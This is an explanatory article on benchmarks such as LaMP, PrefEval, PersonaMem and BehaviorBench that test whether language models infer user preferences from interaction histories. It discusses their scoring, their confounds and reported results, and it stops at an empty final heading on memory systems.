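# Benchmarks Testing Whether Language Models Infer User Preferences from Interaction Histories

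## What it means to infer a preference from a history

Preference inference means using a record of what a particular person has said and done to work out what they want. This record, called the interaction history, contains past conversations, choices, ratings or writings that a language model receives along with a new request. A preference is what the person wants from an option, which is why they would choose it over another. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks for this task, including LaMP, PrefEval and PersonaMem. For each item, these benchmarks give a model a history and a request, then compare its answer with the one this user would want, or the one the benchmark's builders have reason to think the user would want.

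The usual formal statement is short. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, define a personalized model as one that returns

y = argmax P(y | q, C_u),

the most probable response y given a query q and C_u, the data available about user u. Those data can include a profile (age, occupation), earlier questions and answers, reviews the user wrote, or a list of films with a rating beside each. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, use a narrower version. Their user profile is a set of pairs, each holding a past input and the output that the user produced or approved for it.

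The formula does not include the preference, because nobody can observe it. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a model to a user without retraining, treats it as a hidden quantity, namely how satisfied the user would be with a given response to a given request. That satisfaction exists only in the user's judgment, and what the user does next, such as asking for a change, is indirect evidence of it. So a model can predict a user's behaviour well and still get the preference wrong, which is the main reason benchmark scores are hard to interpret.

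### Why assistants work from histories

A company could train a separate model for every customer, but Salemi and colleagues point out that this would take a lot of computing and storage for a service with millions or billions of users. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), who introduced PrefEval in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, make a similar argument for using one chatbot that adapts to everybody. Training only a small set of extra weights for each user takes less computing and storage, but the company still has to train and store those weights. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put information about the user into its input, as raw history, retrieved parts of that history, or a summary.

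ChatGPT's memory works in this last way, and it has come to rely more on inference. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post announcing the 2026 version, the April 2024 feature saved notes mainly in response to strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from many past chats without being asked, and the 2026 system builds on that process. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. People wrote most of that material for purposes other than telling an assistant what they like.

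A misreading can do more harm when the system is an agent, which plans and acts through software tools. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the stored picture of the user shapes the agent's actions, the actions shape later interactions, and those interactions revise the picture. If an agent books the wrong kind of room and the user doesn't bother to object, the booking becomes a misleading item in the history the agent uses next time.

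### Four abilities behind one score

An explicit preference is one the user states, while an implicit preference is one a model must infer from what the user says or does. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to reveal the writer's dining habits. Xu and colleagues note that explicit preferences are informative but sparse. In the social-media records behind a later version of the benchmark, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), only about five percent of the signal is explicit. The rest is behavior such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it.

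Researchers disagree about what counts as an implicit preference. PrefEval includes dialogues in which the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) objects that users in these dialogues often explain their choices, which makes the preference nearly explicit. OpenAI classifies "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference, though the user states the fact outright and only the wish for local restaurants must be inferred. Two benchmarks that report scores for "implicit preference" may therefore require very different amounts of inference.

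A single benchmark score can combine four abilities. OpenAI's post has a useful example, a traveller who is planning a few free days in Singapore, likes hotels with strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar.

- **Recalling a stated preference.** The traveller once wrote that the air conditioning must be strong. The model has to find that sentence, perhaps months of conversation later.
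- **Inferring an unstated preference.** Suppose the traveller never mentioned quiet dinners but turned down one lively bar after another. Now the model has no sentence to find.
- **Applying a preference to a new request.** The traveller asks only for an itinerary. The model has to connect the dinner preference to the evenings, and leave it out of a question about visas. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests this step directly with a prompt under which the model marks the preferences in each past conversation "apply" or "suppress".
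- **Knowing why the user chose as they did.** The bars may have been too loud, too crowded or too uncomfortable. In OpenAI's sample answer, the model steers the traveller away from hawker centres (halls of food stalls) because of a dislike of cramped seating. A loud restaurant with large tables would suit a person with that complaint, and would be a poor choice for somebody who minds noise.

A multiple-choice question about dinner gives one mark for both inferring a preference and using it, so a model that inferred the preference correctly but failed to use it gets the same zero as a model that never noticed it. OpenAI evaluates some of these steps separately. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's 2026 figures as 82.8% for factual recall and 71.3% for preference adherence, up from 67.9% and 55.3% the year before.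 These are in-house tests with different questions, so the 11.5-point gap does not measure how much harder it is to follow a preference than to recall a fact.

Tests of whether a model understands the reason for a choice are the rarest. Zhao and colleagues name four capabilities that PrefEval requires: inferring preferences, retrieving them over a long conversation, following them, and doing so unprompted. A model could have all four without knowing why the user holds the preference. The original PersonaMem, introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), does test whether a model can apply a reason from one domain to another. In one example, a user likes a yoga class because it has a fixed weekly schedule, and later complains of having no time to cook; the right response suggests a weekly scheduled delivery of bento boxes. But the user states the reason in the conversation,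 so the model doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. PersonaMem-v3 attempts to test that inference too, with twelve types of "hidden persona" meant to capture the motives beneath a user's likes. However, the benchmark's own pipeline inferred those motives from the engagement records, so if it mistook something that merely accompanies a preference for the reason behind it, the answer key contains that mistake.

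### Quiet hotels and independent hotels

An invented example shows how that mistake arises. A user has always booked hotels that were quiet and independently owned. She now asks for a flat and can choose between a quiet one owned by a large rental company and one above a busy street, rented directly from its owner. One model infers from her bookings that she wants quiet, while another infers that she avoids chains. Both models correctly predict all her past bookings, but they pick different flats.

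If she chose these places because they are quiet, independent ownership is a *spurious correlate*, a feature that accompanies a person's choices in the history but is not a reason for them. Her bookings form a *confounded history*, one in which the reason for the choices and a spurious correlate always, or nearly always, occur together. If she instead chose them because she dislikes chains, quiet is the spurious correlate and the history is exactly the same, so we can't tell from the bookings which reason is hers. (She may also care about both, in which case whether the flat suits her depends on how much she cares about each.) More bookings of the same kind will not help, since both explanations predict them equally well. We would need a booking at a place that is quiet or independently owned, but not both.

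People who train reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two behaviours a person would prefer, ran into a version of this problem earlier. They call it causal confusion, meaning that the model comes to depend on a spurious correlation in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent trained to get the coin can learn to run to the right instead. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models did well on comparisons held back from training, yet agents optimized against those rewards performed badly at the actual task. A reward model can therefore score well on held-out comparisons even if it has learned the wrong goal. Larger datasets mostly failed to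 fix the problem, except with a simulated runner called Half Cheetah, where the learned reward was seriously wrong only with the smallest dataset. So more data can help, depending on what the additional data contain.

One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects remarks such as "I prefer this path because it avoids collisions" and trains the reward model to explain the choice through the feature mentioned in the remark. A hotel guest who writes that she slept well because there was no traffic provides the same kind of evidence, which a list of bookings does not contain.

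### What accompanies choices in real histories

Real histories contain several correlates that are harder to notice than hotel ownership.

Topic is probably the most pervasive confound. If a person's history is mostly about politics, a model can often classify their next article from its topic alone. Topic also complicates the obvious check, which is to give the model a stranger's history and see whether its accuracy falls. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* that the stranger's history differs in topic as well as in preferences, so either could cause the fall.

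Group membership works differently, because a model can use it with hardly any history. PersonaMem-v2 gives its simulated people some preferences that are stereotypical for their background, some that run against the stereotype, and some that are neutral. *SubtleMemory* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses this material, prints the lists for one persona. The stereotypical preferences include spicy jollof rice and traditional Nigerian holiday celebrations, the anti-stereotypical ones include Nordic noir television and Scandinavian-inspired design, and homemade pizza is neutral. A model's population prior is what it expects of people in general, or of a demographic group, before it reads any evidence about this user. With that prior, a model could get the jollof rice right without inferring anything about the individual, but it would miss the Nordic noir.

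Ratings reflect how a person uses the scale as well as what they like. In one LaMP task, the model reads an Amazon review and predicts how many stars the reviewer gave, using their earlier reviews and ratings as the history. If a reviewer gives nearly everything five stars, a model that always predicts five will score well, but its score is little evidence that it has inferred what the reviewer wants from a product.

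A user's choices depend on popularity and availability as well as taste. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that a click may result from the user's preference or from the item's popularity. It says that people's tendency to follow others leads systems to overestimate how much they like some items. It also describes a spurious correlation between clicks and exposure, meaning what a recommender shows people. If the towns the hotel guest visited had only independent hotels, her record of avoiding chains reflects which hotels were available.

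*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) argues that users can also create a correlation themselves when they choose under uncertainty. A traveller can rarely tell from a listing how quiet a room is. If she believes that independent hotels tend to be quieter, she will pick them for that reason, and ownership will predict her bookings very well even though she doesn't care who owns the building. If she had a reliable noise rating, the pattern could disappear.

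These problems differ from ordinary noise, which needs a different remedy. In PersonaMem-v3, Jiang and colleagues treat a single action as weak evidence, since a user who skips a post may dislike it or may just be busy. They award one point for each explicit action that supports a candidate preference and half a point for each implicit one, and they keep a long-term preference only when it reaches 20 points on explicit evidence or 50 on implicit. This is a sensible way to filter out accidents, but it does not address confounding, because each choice of a quiet, independent hotel adds a point to both explanations.

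### Where the right answers come from

To score a model's inferences, benchmark builders need to know what the user wanted, and they can get that information in three ways. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) compares benchmarks partly by the source of the preference, which largely determines what a correct answer can prove.

LaMP takes its answers from real records, such as the paper a researcher cited, the tag a viewer put on a film, or the stars a customer gave. These records seldom include the person's reason. PrefEval instead uses 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later query, all written for the benchmark. It places the preference in a conversation and adds unrelated chat before the query. The user's intended preference is therefore known exactly, but the model has less to infer.

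The first two versions of PersonaMem use simulated people. A language model writes a persona with a set of preferences, then writes conversations in which those preferences come up. The builders therefore know each preference even if the simulated user never states it. How they have the model generate this text determines whether a preference can be distinguished from the persona's background, favourite topics and habits.

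PersonaMem-v3 combines real social-media activity with simulation. To protect privacy, its source dataset pools about ten users with overlapping interests and resamples their actions into synthetic users. A language model then writes a fuller life for each one. Each history is therefore supposed to reveal one person's preferences, but its real actions come from several people.

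## LaMP and the prediction of what a person did next

Salemi and colleagues released the first version of LaMP in April 2023, and researchers were still reporting scores on it in 2026. Its correct answers come from real records. Each item has an input x, the output y that a particular user produced, and that user's profile P_u (the interaction history). The model sees x and part of the profile, and is scored on how close its answer comes to y.

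| Task | Input | Right answer | Profile (average size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1, citation identification | A paper's title and two possible references | The reference the paper cites | Titles and abstracts of the author's papers (91) |
| LaMP-2, movie tagging | A film description and 15 tags | The tag this user gave the film | Other films the user tagged, with the tags (159) |
| LaMP-3, product rating | The text of an Amazon review | The reviewer's stars, from 1 to 5 | The reviewer's other reviews and stars (188) |
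| LaMP-4, news headlines | A HuffPost article | Its published headline | The writer's other articles and headlines (287) |
| LaMP-5, scholarly titles | A paper's abstract | Its title | The author's other abstracts and titles (90) |
| LaMP-6, email subjects | The body of an email | Its subject line | The sender's other emails and subject lines (81) |
| LaMP-7, tweet paraphrasing | ChatGPT's paraphrase of a tweet | The original tweet | The user's other tweets (18) |

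History lengths vary widely around the averages. A film tagger needs only five tagged films to qualify, while a product reviewer needs at least 100 reviews.

### How the profile reaches the model

FlanT5-base, the main model in the original experiments, read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a profile of 287 news articles is far longer than that. Salemi and colleagues therefore search the profile and put only a few items into the prompt:

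x̄ = φ_p(x, R(φ_q(x), P_u, k))

The function φ_q turns the input into a search query, which in LaMP is the text of the input itself. The retriever R returns the k profile items that best match the query, and φ_p combines them with the request to make the final prompt x̄. Salemi and colleagues compare four ways of choosing items, which are BM25, which matches words, Contriever, which matches meaning, taking the latest items, and taking random ones. They also try fusion-in-decoder, in which the model encodes 16 items separately and combines them as it writes its answer. The model must be trained to use this method.

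BM25 and Contriever both retrieve records that resemble the new input, so the model mostly sees what the user did on the same topic. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Less Is Personal* that such a record may reveal nothing particular to this user and may help only because it is a good example of how to do the task.

LaMP splits its data in two ways. In the user-based split, no one in the test set appears in the training set, so the scores measure how well a method works for new users. In the time-based split, the model answers questions about a user's most recent records using a profile of older ones. This is closer to the situation of an assistant, which has only past records to work with. In the user-based version of the rating task, by contrast, LaMP picks one review at random and puts all the others in the profile, including any the customer wrote later.

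### Two items from input to score

In an invented example, a user has tagged 40 films, and the next one is about a city where the state assigns everybody a job. The model must pick one of 15 tags for it. *ClusterRAG* (2026) lists them all, and they include "dystopia", "social commentary", "comedy" and "based on a book". Contriever finds the four films in the user's profile with the most similar descriptions. The user tagged three of them "dystopia" and one "social commentary". The prompt gives these four descriptions with their tags, then the new description and the question. The model answers "dystopia".

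This user's tag was "social commentary", so the model gets no credit, although its answer also fits the film. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model picks the user's tag. LaMP also reports F1, which combines how often the model is right when it uses a tag with the share of that tag's films it finds. For product ratings, the main measure is mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ|ŷ − y|, the average difference in stars between the predicted rating ŷ and the user's rating y. A second measure, root mean squared error, penalizes large misses more heavily.

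The headline task starts the same way. In the paper's example, the correct headline is "The Best Cheap Wine: Two Buck Chuck vs Three Wishes". The model gets the article's text along with, say, four earlier articles by the same writer and their headlines. Salemi and colleagues keep 256 of FlanT5-base's 512 tokens for the request and divide the rest equally among the earlier articles, which leaves 64 tokens for each article and its headline. To fit that limit, they trim the article first and keep the headline.

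Suppose the model writes "Two Buck Chuck or Three Wishes: Which Cheap Wine Wins?" LaMP scores this with ROUGE, which counts the words it shares with the real headline. Each headline has ten words and they share seven, so ROUGE-1 is 0.7. ROUGE-L counts only the longest sequence of words that appears in both headlines in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that is "two buck chuck three wishes", which gives 0.5. A headline such as "We Tasted Two Bargain Bottles and Picked a Winner" shares one word and scores about 0.1, even if the writer would have been happy to use it. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics leave the user out of the evaluation.

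### The gains in 2023 and 2026

In the original experiments, history improved scores by an average of 23.5% for a model fine-tuned on each task, meaning trained further on examples of it. The average improvement was 12.2% for an off-the-shelf model such as FlanT5-XXL. In *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024) also trained the retriever, using the quality of the model's answers as the training signal. Their best method beat the model without history by an average of 15.3% and the previous best method by 5.5%.

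To show current scores, the table lists results from two 2026 methods beside the best 2023 scores for new users. In *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026) compress a user's history into a vector, add another vector for a group of similar users, and feed both to Qwen2.5-7B. The method in *Less Is Personal*, used here with Qwen3.5-9B, adds profile items one at a time, favouring those that help more than comparable records from other people, and stops when another item no longer seems useful enough to justify its length.

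| Task and measure | FlanT5-base (2023), without → with history | Qwen2.5-7B (2026), without → with history | Qwen3.5-9B (2026), with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, accuracy | 0.518 → 0.754 | 0.464 → 0.631 | 0.686 |
| Film tag, accuracy | 0.468 → 0.642 | 0.366 → 0.531 | 0.539 |
| Rating, mean error in stars (lower is better) | 0.275 → 0.236 | 0.498 → 0.260 | 0.269 |
| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.153 → 0.186 | 0.145 → 0.193 | 0.199 |
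| Scholarly title, ROUGE-1 | 0.418 → 0.450 | 0.441 → 0.516 | 0.482 |
| Email subject, ROUGE-1 | 0.379 → 0.587 | not run | not run |
| Tweet, ROUGE-1 | 0.509 → 0.528 | 0.448 → 0.535 | 0.530 |

Comparisons across the columns are rough because the models and some of the test items differ. Wang and colleagues, for example, use LaMP's validation sets because the organizers don't release the test answers. Still, the 2023 model has the best scores on all three classification tasks, despite having only 250 million parameters. Salemi and colleagues had trained it on thousands of examples of each task, whereas both 2026 methods leave the language model's weights unchanged.

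Training on the task could also account for some of the 2026 gains, because it can teach the system what LaMP answers look like. Wang and colleagues train the small layers that pass their user vectors to the model, but they compare the result with a model that has had no training on the task. With ordinary retrieval by meaning and no such training, accuracy on citations rises from 0.464 to 0.529, well below the 0.631 in the table.

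The film tags have a more serious problem, and the evidence is in an appendix to the original paper. Salemi and colleagues ran a support vector machine, a conventional text classifier, on the film description without any user history. It scored 0.609 for new users, against 0.642 for the best personalized model. In the time-based split, the scores were 0.647 and 0.661. History therefore appears to add 17 points when FlanT5-base is compared with and without it, but only about three points when the comparison is with the best method that ignores the user. One plausible explanation is that popular films appear in many users' histories, so a classifier can learn which tag people usually give them. The possibility of such a population prior is a good reason to try the task with another person's history, as later researchers did.

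The citation gain holds up better under the same check. The classifier scored 0.523 on the citation task, close to chance, so the improvement to 0.754 seems to depend on the author's papers.

When a model writes email subjects for new users, a random email by a stranger helps almost as much as one by the same sender. Adding one random email from anywhere in the collection raised ROUGE-1 from 0.379 to 0.473, nearly half of the eventual gain, while a random email by the same sender raised it to 0.486. Salemi and colleagues included this task because its emails are not public, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training, whereas it may have seen the tweets, papers and reviews in the other six tasks. But that also makes the emails hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues leave the task out for this reason, as does *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026), which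 calls LaMP the standard testbed for its kind of method. Recent scores therefore come from the six tasks where memorization is a bigger concern.

### What each right answer records

Salemi and colleagues chose film tagging because people tag films differently, depending on how they understand a tag and what they notice in a film. These differences do not necessarily reflect what people want to watch. For example, someone who loves violent films and someone who dislikes them might both use "violence", one of the 15 tags.

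Movie tagging replaced an earlier LaMP-2 task, news categorization, which Salemi and colleagues have deprecated (the data are still on LaMP's website). According to *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), the model in the older task predicts the category of an article the user wrote, based on the user's other articles and their categories. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) describes the task as sorting news by user preferences such as "past reading history". A record of behaviour can easily be mistaken for a record of taste in this task, because a journalist who covers politics may have been assigned to it and may read only sport at home.

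Product ratings are different because the stars record how satisfied somebody was. *PRISP* (2026) reasonably says that they reflect the customer's subjective preferences and not the objective quality of the product. But the model also gets the customer's review. If the review complains that a kettle leaked on the second day, the model can predict a low rating without knowing anything about the customer's preferences. In 2023, history reduced the average error for new users by only 0.04 stars, and it could have done so by showing how generous the reviewer is with stars. Salemi and colleagues note that the task is somewhat artificial, since reviews usually come with a rating.

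In the citation task, the model must pick one of two papers, but the author never faced that choice. LaMP takes one reference from the author's paper and pairs it with a paper that a co-author cited elsewhere and the author did not. If there is no such paper, it uses one cited by a random researcher. The author may never have heard of the second paper, and may have cited the first to disagree with it. A model that learns the author's research topics from the profile can do well without knowing why the author prefers one paper to another.

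The other four tasks are about writing. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) describes the headline and tweet tasks as tests of whether a model can capture stylistic patterns, which is fair. Style is relevant to preference because people who ask for a draft often want it to sound like them, though some ask for help because they don't like how they write.

It's also unclear whose style some of these answers reflect. A HuffPost headline has to fit the publication and attract its readers, and an editor may have written it. If an article has several authors, LaMP credits the first. Co-authors may have written a paper's title together, but LaMP treats it as the work of whichever author's profile it is using. Email replies normally keep the subject line of the first message, and LaMP's published filtering steps do not remove replies. A retriever could therefore find an earlier message from the same thread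 and give the model the answer word for word.

A user's tweets at least have a single author, but including them has a mixed effect on scores. FlanT5-XXL without fine-tuning did slightly worse with the user's tweets (0.448) than without them (0.453). Wang and colleagues found that adding recent tweets lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.448 to 0.418, although their trained method raised it to 0.535.

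Only the rating task has a correct answer that directly records whether someone got what they wanted, and the task's input mostly reveals that answer. Citation identification mainly tests knowledge of a researcher's field. Film tagging and the four writing tasks test whether a model can reproduce a person's habits, which may be useful to that person but is a different ability from inferring what they want.

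### Longer answers and stated needs

LongLaMP (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) is one of two extensions that address LaMP's very short outputs. It covers four kinds of longer text, including whole emails and reviews. A model must maintain the user's style over many sentences while staying coherent. This makes the writing more realistic, but the benchmark still tests whether a model can reproduce how somebody writes.

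*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) tests models on writing long answers to personal questions in areas such as entertainment, lifestyle and society. The questions come from online forums, and a person's earlier questions serve as the history. People often add a paragraph explaining what they need to know, from which the benchmark's builders can learn something about what the asker wanted that they could not learn from a film tag or a headline.

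### BehaviorBench: predicting real bets

*BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) returns to predicting behaviour, but with users' money at stake. It uses public records from Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy and sell shares in the outcomes of events such as elections and interest-rate decisions. Each "user" is a wallet, an account with no name attached. The benchmark covers 2,000 wallets, with 141,445 items in its Belief task and 1,485,972 in its Trade task.

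In the Belief task, the model predicts which outcome a wallet will end up backing and how strongly. The answer is calculated from the wallet's purchases minus its sales. If a wallet buys 100 YES shares, sells 40 of them and buys 20 NO shares, it finishes with 60 YES and 20 NO. Its final side is YES and its "confidence" is 60/80, or 0.75. In the Trade task, the model predicts whether the wallet will buy or sell in a single transaction, and how much.

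Yang and colleagues test eleven models with three kinds of history. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on both tasks:

| What the model sees besides the event | Belief: correct side | Trade: correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no-personalization baseline) | 53.13% | 52.85% |
| The wallet's recent history | 70.75% | 75.38% |
| A written profile based on that history | 73.20% | 69.11% |
| Examples from similar wallets | 71.03% | 68.86% |

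The baseline is a single figure for all eleven models, and Yang and colleagues do not name the model that produced it, so the gap of about 20 points is large but we can't tell exactly how much GPT-5.4 gained from the history. History also improved the estimates of confidence, with the average error falling from 0.34 to 0.08 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a written profile. Yang and colleagues say that history consistently beats the baseline, which is nearly right, though four of the 66 accuracy results are below it, all from smaller models.

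On the Belief task, models did better with the right wallet's profile than with no profile, and worse with an unrelated wallet's profile. So the improvement did not come merely from more text in the prompt. For predicting trades, the detailed sequence of recent transactions usually helped more than a summary, probably because the next trade depends on what the wallet has just done.

In the last row of the table, GPT-5.4 reads none of the wallet's own trades. It instead reads examples from similar wallets, which the benchmark finds using the wallet's past behaviour. In the paper's sample item, these examples show how the other wallets bet on the same Federal Reserve decision the model is asked about. GPT-5.4 does about as well on the Belief task with these examples as with the wallet's own recent history.

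Real people produced the answers in BehaviorBench and LaMP, which gives both an important advantage over benchmarks that use simulated people. A model cannot score well on them just by sharing another language model's idea of what people are like. The traders in BehaviorBench were also risking their own money, so they had a reason to choose carefully. Still, it takes some effort to be sure that the trades came from people. Yang and colleagues stop their data at the end of 2025 because trading volume jumped in January 2026, plausibly because more of it was automated. They also warn that one person may control several wallets.

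Like LaMP, BehaviorBench has no record of why people acted as they did. Yang and colleagues say that their labels are revealed behaviour, not private beliefs, and that the size of a trade can depend on fees or on a strategy that the data do not show. A bet is even weaker evidence of a preference than of a belief. The wallet's record would be the same for someone who bets against an interest-rate cut because she expects rates to stay where they are and for someone who wants a cut but bets against it to help cover her higher mortgage payments if it doesn't happen.

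## PrefEval and preferences planted in a conversation

PrefEval (Zhao et al., ICLR 2025) inserts a known user preference into a conversation and, later, a question whose answer should reflect it. Its 1,000 preference-query pairs cover 20 topics, including hotels, diet, video games and pets. Each preference comes in one explicit and two implicit forms, which makes 3,000 test items.

Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet write about 10,000 candidate pairs, each with a preference and a question. Human labellers and language models removed pairs whose question contradicted the preference, already agreed with it, or left out information needed for an answer. The researchers also asked five models the questions without giving them the preferences, and favoured pairs where the answers often violated the preference. About 3,000 pairs remained, and the researchers picked roughly 50 per topic from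 these by hand.

Zhao and colleagues chose questions for which a generic answer would likely violate the user's preference. For example, a user with a phobia of birds asks for an interactive pet for an apartment, and a user who never wears floral patterns asks about spring dresses. An otherwise good answer is likely to suggest a bird or a floral dress. Many of the preferences are prohibitions because a generic answer can only violate a preference that rules out something common. Because the questions were chosen this way, a model's accuracy on PrefEval does not estimate how often it fails to follow users' preferences in everyday use.

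### One preference in three forms

In one example, the planted preference is that the user has a severe gluten intolerance and strictly avoids restaurants that serve food containing gluten. In the test query at the end of the conversation, the user mentions an upcoming visit to Rome and asks for must-try local restaurants.

In the explicit form, the user states the preference and the reason for it in one sentence.

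In the choice-based form, the user asks about lunch near the office. The assistant suggests a salad bar at a health food store with many gluten-free choices, a sandwich shop with panini on fresh bread, an Italian restaurant known for homemade pasta, and a pub with burgers and beer. The user picks the salad bar and says the others don't work for them.

In the persona-driven form, the user is an elementary school librarian who asks for reading event ideas, then about children's novels and a trip to a bookstore. The librarian mentions liking places with a café that sells gluten-free snacks, "due to my severe intolerance". The preference comes up only in passing, but the user does state it.

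Zhao and colleagues then separate the preference from the query with up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. In the generation task, the model answers the query in its own words. In the classification task, it chooses among four options, only one of which fits the preference.

### How the judge scores an answer

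Claude 3 Sonnet judges each generated answer with four separate yes-or-no checks: whether the answer violates the preference, whether it mentions any preference, whether it misstates the preference, and whether it is helpful. Four combinations of results count as errors. The sample answers in this table are invented.

| Error | Result of the checks | An answer about Rome with this error |
|---|---|---|
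| Preference-unaware violation | Violates the preference and mentions none | Lists famous pasta restaurants |
| Preference hallucination | Violates the preference and states a wrong one | "Since you're vegetarian", then meatless pasta |
| Inconsistency | States the right preference but violates it | Notes the intolerance, then suggests an ordinary pizzeria |
| Unhelpful response | No violation, but no useful answer | Apologizes for having no record of the user's diet |

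Accuracy is the share of answers with none of these errors. An answer that never mentions gluten can therefore pass if its suggestions happen to suit the user. An answer can also state the wrong preference and pass, because a hallucination only counts as an error when the recommendations also violate the true preference. The judge accepts a risky suggestion if the answer acknowledges the preference and explains how to avoid the conflict, which is lenient when the user won't enter a restaurant that serves gluten. It does not check whether the recommended restaurants have gluten-free food. *Towards Realistic Personalization* (2026) criticizes this binary scoring as coarse.

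Within those rules, the judge is fairly reliable. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of its evaluations by hand and found a 5% error rate. Human annotators compared on 100 evaluations of each form agreed with the judge's final verdict in 97% of explicit, 92% of choice-based and 96% of persona-driven cases. Agreement was lowest, at 86%, on whether an answer to a choice-based item violated the preference. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so differences of a few points between models deserve little weight, but the main results involve much larger differences.

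### Distance and reminders

Without any special prompting, accuracy on explicit preferences fell from roughly 80% to below 30% once five unrelated turns came between preference and query. After ten turns, the averages for six models ranged from 10% to 17%. (The paper's abstract puts most models below 10% at this point, but in the appendix only one of these six is.)

Zhao and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest, called Reminder, adds a sentence after the query asking for an answer consistent with "my preference". In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search model finds the five earlier exchanges most similar to the query and adds them to the prompt. The table shows Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy after 10, 70 and 300 turns (300 turns is about 100,000 tokens).

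| Preference form | No help | Reminder | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 13%, 8%, 8% | 99%, 87%, 55% | 92%, 78%, 70% |
| Choice-based | 7%, 6%, 6% | 91%, 77%, 55% | 91%, 80%, 66% |
| Persona-driven | 7%, 6%, 7% | 93%, 66%, 56% | 80%, 65%, 66% |

At ten turns, adding a one-sentence reminder raises accuracy on explicit preferences from 13% to 99%. The model could therefore find and follow the preference, but rarely did so without the reminder. Still, the reminder is a substantial hint because it reveals that the conversation contains a relevant preference. A user who remembers to add it could restate the preference almost as easily.

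With the reminder, the model scores about 55% on all three forms of preference at 300 turns. The implicit forms are harder at shorter distances, but at 300 turns the model's main difficulty is probably finding the relevant passage, however the user expressed the preference.

Zhao and colleagues think RAG's success suggests that following preferences may depend on retrieval. But their RAG prompt also includes an instruction to adhere to any preferences in the retrieved exchanges, so it combines retrieval with a reminder. RAG does worst at short range on the persona-driven form, perhaps because the search model searches for text about restaurants, for example, when the remark about gluten is in a conversation about bookstores.

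More elaborate prompts helped less. With explicit preferences at 70 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet reached 63% when prompted to criticize and revise its answer, and 34% when the prompt included worked examples of reasoning about preferences. Prompting also reduced the number of answers that ignored the user, but invented preferences became more common, and Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer because it supposedly lacked context.

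Some stronger models of 2024 did no better without a reminder. On the restaurant topic, a hard one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each scored 7% after ten turns, while o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored 50%. After 300 turns, with a reminder, o1-preview scored 98%, GPT-4o scored 23%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 5% or less.

The classification task is much easier than generation. With explicit preferences about 3,000 tokens back and no reminder, the six models chose the right option 42% to 74% of the time, compared with 10% to 17% accuracy in generation. Random guessing would score 25%, and a list in which one restaurant is gluten-free may prompt the model to use the earlier remark. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the two tasks and recommend classification as a cheaper substitute. This substitution is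 reasonable for ranking methods, but a classification score overstates how often a model will remember the preference when it has no list to choose from.

In a 100-turn conversation, models did worst when the preference came near the middle, but the main experiments put it at the start. Models followed a preference better when other preferences were added, even unrelated ones, perhaps because these drew the model's attention to what the user likes. If so, a single preference among strangers' chats may be harder to follow than one in a real user's history, which would contain many.

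### Training on stated preferences

Since the models could mostly follow a preference when reminded, Zhao and colleagues trained one to do so without the reminder. They collected Mistral-7B's answers to queries that included a reminder on 80% of the topics, removed the reminders, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting queries and answers. On the remaining topics, the fine-tuned model beat RAG without any prompting. Training on conversations with ten unrelated turns also helped it follow preferences across 70 such turns.

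All the training examples used explicit preferences, so the results on implicit ones are informative. With five unrelated turns before the query, accuracy rose as follows:

| Topic | Persona-driven, before → after | Choice-based, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 2% → 55% | 4% → 14% |
| Hotels | 15% → 74% | 11% → 52% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that training on explicit preferences also strengthens the ability to infer them. The larger gains on persona-driven dialogues suggest that part of the improvement comes simply from learning to detect stated preferences, which those dialogues contain. Choice-based dialogues more often require the model to interpret a choice, and on those about restaurants, the trained model still failed six times out of seven.

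### Memory systems in 2026

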